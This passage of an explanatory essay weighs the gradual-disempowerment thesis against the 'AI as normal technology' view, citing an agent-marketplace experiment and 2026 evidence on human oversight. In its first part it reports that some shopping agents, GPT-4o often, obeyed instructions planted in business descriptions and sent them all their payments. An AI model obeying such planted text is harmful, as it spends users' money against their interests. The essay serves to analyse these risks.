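If real agents behaved this way, competition would continue but reward the wrong thing. A restaurant that replied a second sooner could gain more customers than one that cut its prices, much as high-frequency traders gained more from speed than from better judgement. This would be a misfire in the strict sense, because buyers would still be getting what they choose. A marketplace could prevent it by holding all offers until a deadline and presenting them together, as in a batch auction.

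The experiment had no human shoppers, so it cannot show that agents choose worse than people, who also often settle for the first acceptable offer. The businesses and agents did not learn from earlier rounds, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may compare more offers before choosing. The tested models already differed greatly in how well they resisted manipulation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost entirely resisted businesses that made false claims or planted instructions in their descriptions, while GPT-4o often sent all its payments to businesses that planted instructions.

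### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation. This condition is more basic than delay, effort or independence. Employers need workers, who then have money to spend. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives them a reason to provide schools and share power. People also control institutions deliberately, through voting and buying, but Kulveit and colleagues think institutions' dependence on people may matter more, and is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

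A strike shows how this dependence works. Suppose a strike costs an employer $1 million a day. If AI can do 90% of the strikers' work, the cost falls to $100,000 a day and the employer can hold out ten times as long for the same loss. The right to strike would lose most of its force without itself changing, which fits the definition of institutional mismatch.

Kulveit and colleagues predict that competition will push firms and governments to reduce human involvement, because those that keep strict human oversight will fall behind. Companies that profit from this could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. People might gradually lose influence without any AI system trying to seize it, and that loss could be permanent and even lead to extinction.

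Retired people are a partial counterexample. They do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, largely because they vote. Deliberate control may therefore protect people for longer than the theory suggests. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. This is doubtful if institutions decay badly, because AI developers also depend on working courts, banks and power companies.

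In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, because firms have to develop products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators before a new ability has much effect. Factories took nearly 40 years to get large productivity gains from electricity, since they first had to change their layouts. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists.

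Narayanan and Kapoor cite the flash crash as a case of successful adaptation, since it led to new circuit breakers. They also think human slowness is "irrelevant in most areas", and that people can give the few very fast tasks to narrow automated tools while keeping overall control. Exchanges did adapt, but they had the advantage that their first disaster mostly reversed itself within half an hour. Speed is also only part of the problem, since a large number of lawsuits can overload a court even if none is filed in milliseconds.

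Both sides agree that having a person approve every action will not last. Narayanan and Kapoor say that either reviewers start approving actions without checking them, or their company loses out to a less safe competitor. But they expect audits, monitoring and automatic limits to replace constant approval, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. They cite driverless cars, where the cautious Waymo did better than the more aggressive Cruise, which lost its licence.

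That outcome depended on being able to trace a crash to a company. They contrast it with social media, where harm is hard to attribute and regulators have been slow to act. A market fall that thousands of agents caused together would be more like the harm from social media.

### What 2026 adds to the dispute

Institutions have mostly been slow to adopt agents, as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. Few British financial firms give agents broad autonomy, and agents still make only a small share of payments. Narayanan and Kapoor note in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, that US growth has been average and unemployment below 5%. But these figures are weak evidence against gradual disempowerment. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified, illustrative model, wages rise at first and collapse only as automation nears completion,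 so gradual disempowerment and Narayanan and Kapoor's theory both predict good wages now.

Evidence about human oversight is more likely to distinguish the two views. At the software company whose developers doubled their output, people reviewed a shrinking share of the changes, the kind of pressure Kulveit and colleagues describe. But AI took over much of the reviewing with no visible drop in quality, which is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The rise in lawsuits without lawyers also fits poorly with disempowerment, because it means more people are using the courts, which many could not afford to do before.

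The greatest difficulty for Kapoor and Narayanan's optimistic view is their own point that attackers can do harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. Many harmless users can also skip that process. A saver can turn on an agent in an afternoon and a plaintiff can draft a complaint in an hour, while a bank or a court may need years to change its procedures. Slow adoption by institutions is reassuring only if users adopt slowly too, because otherwise the gap between them grows.

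The software company avoided this gap because the same managers controlled both the writing and the reviewing of code, and could automate them together. Public institutions rarely have that kind of control. Kapoor and Narayanan favour resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. This would require US agencies to pass rules, fund defences and work together. They concede that decades of accumulated vetoes and procedures have left the federal government bad at all three.
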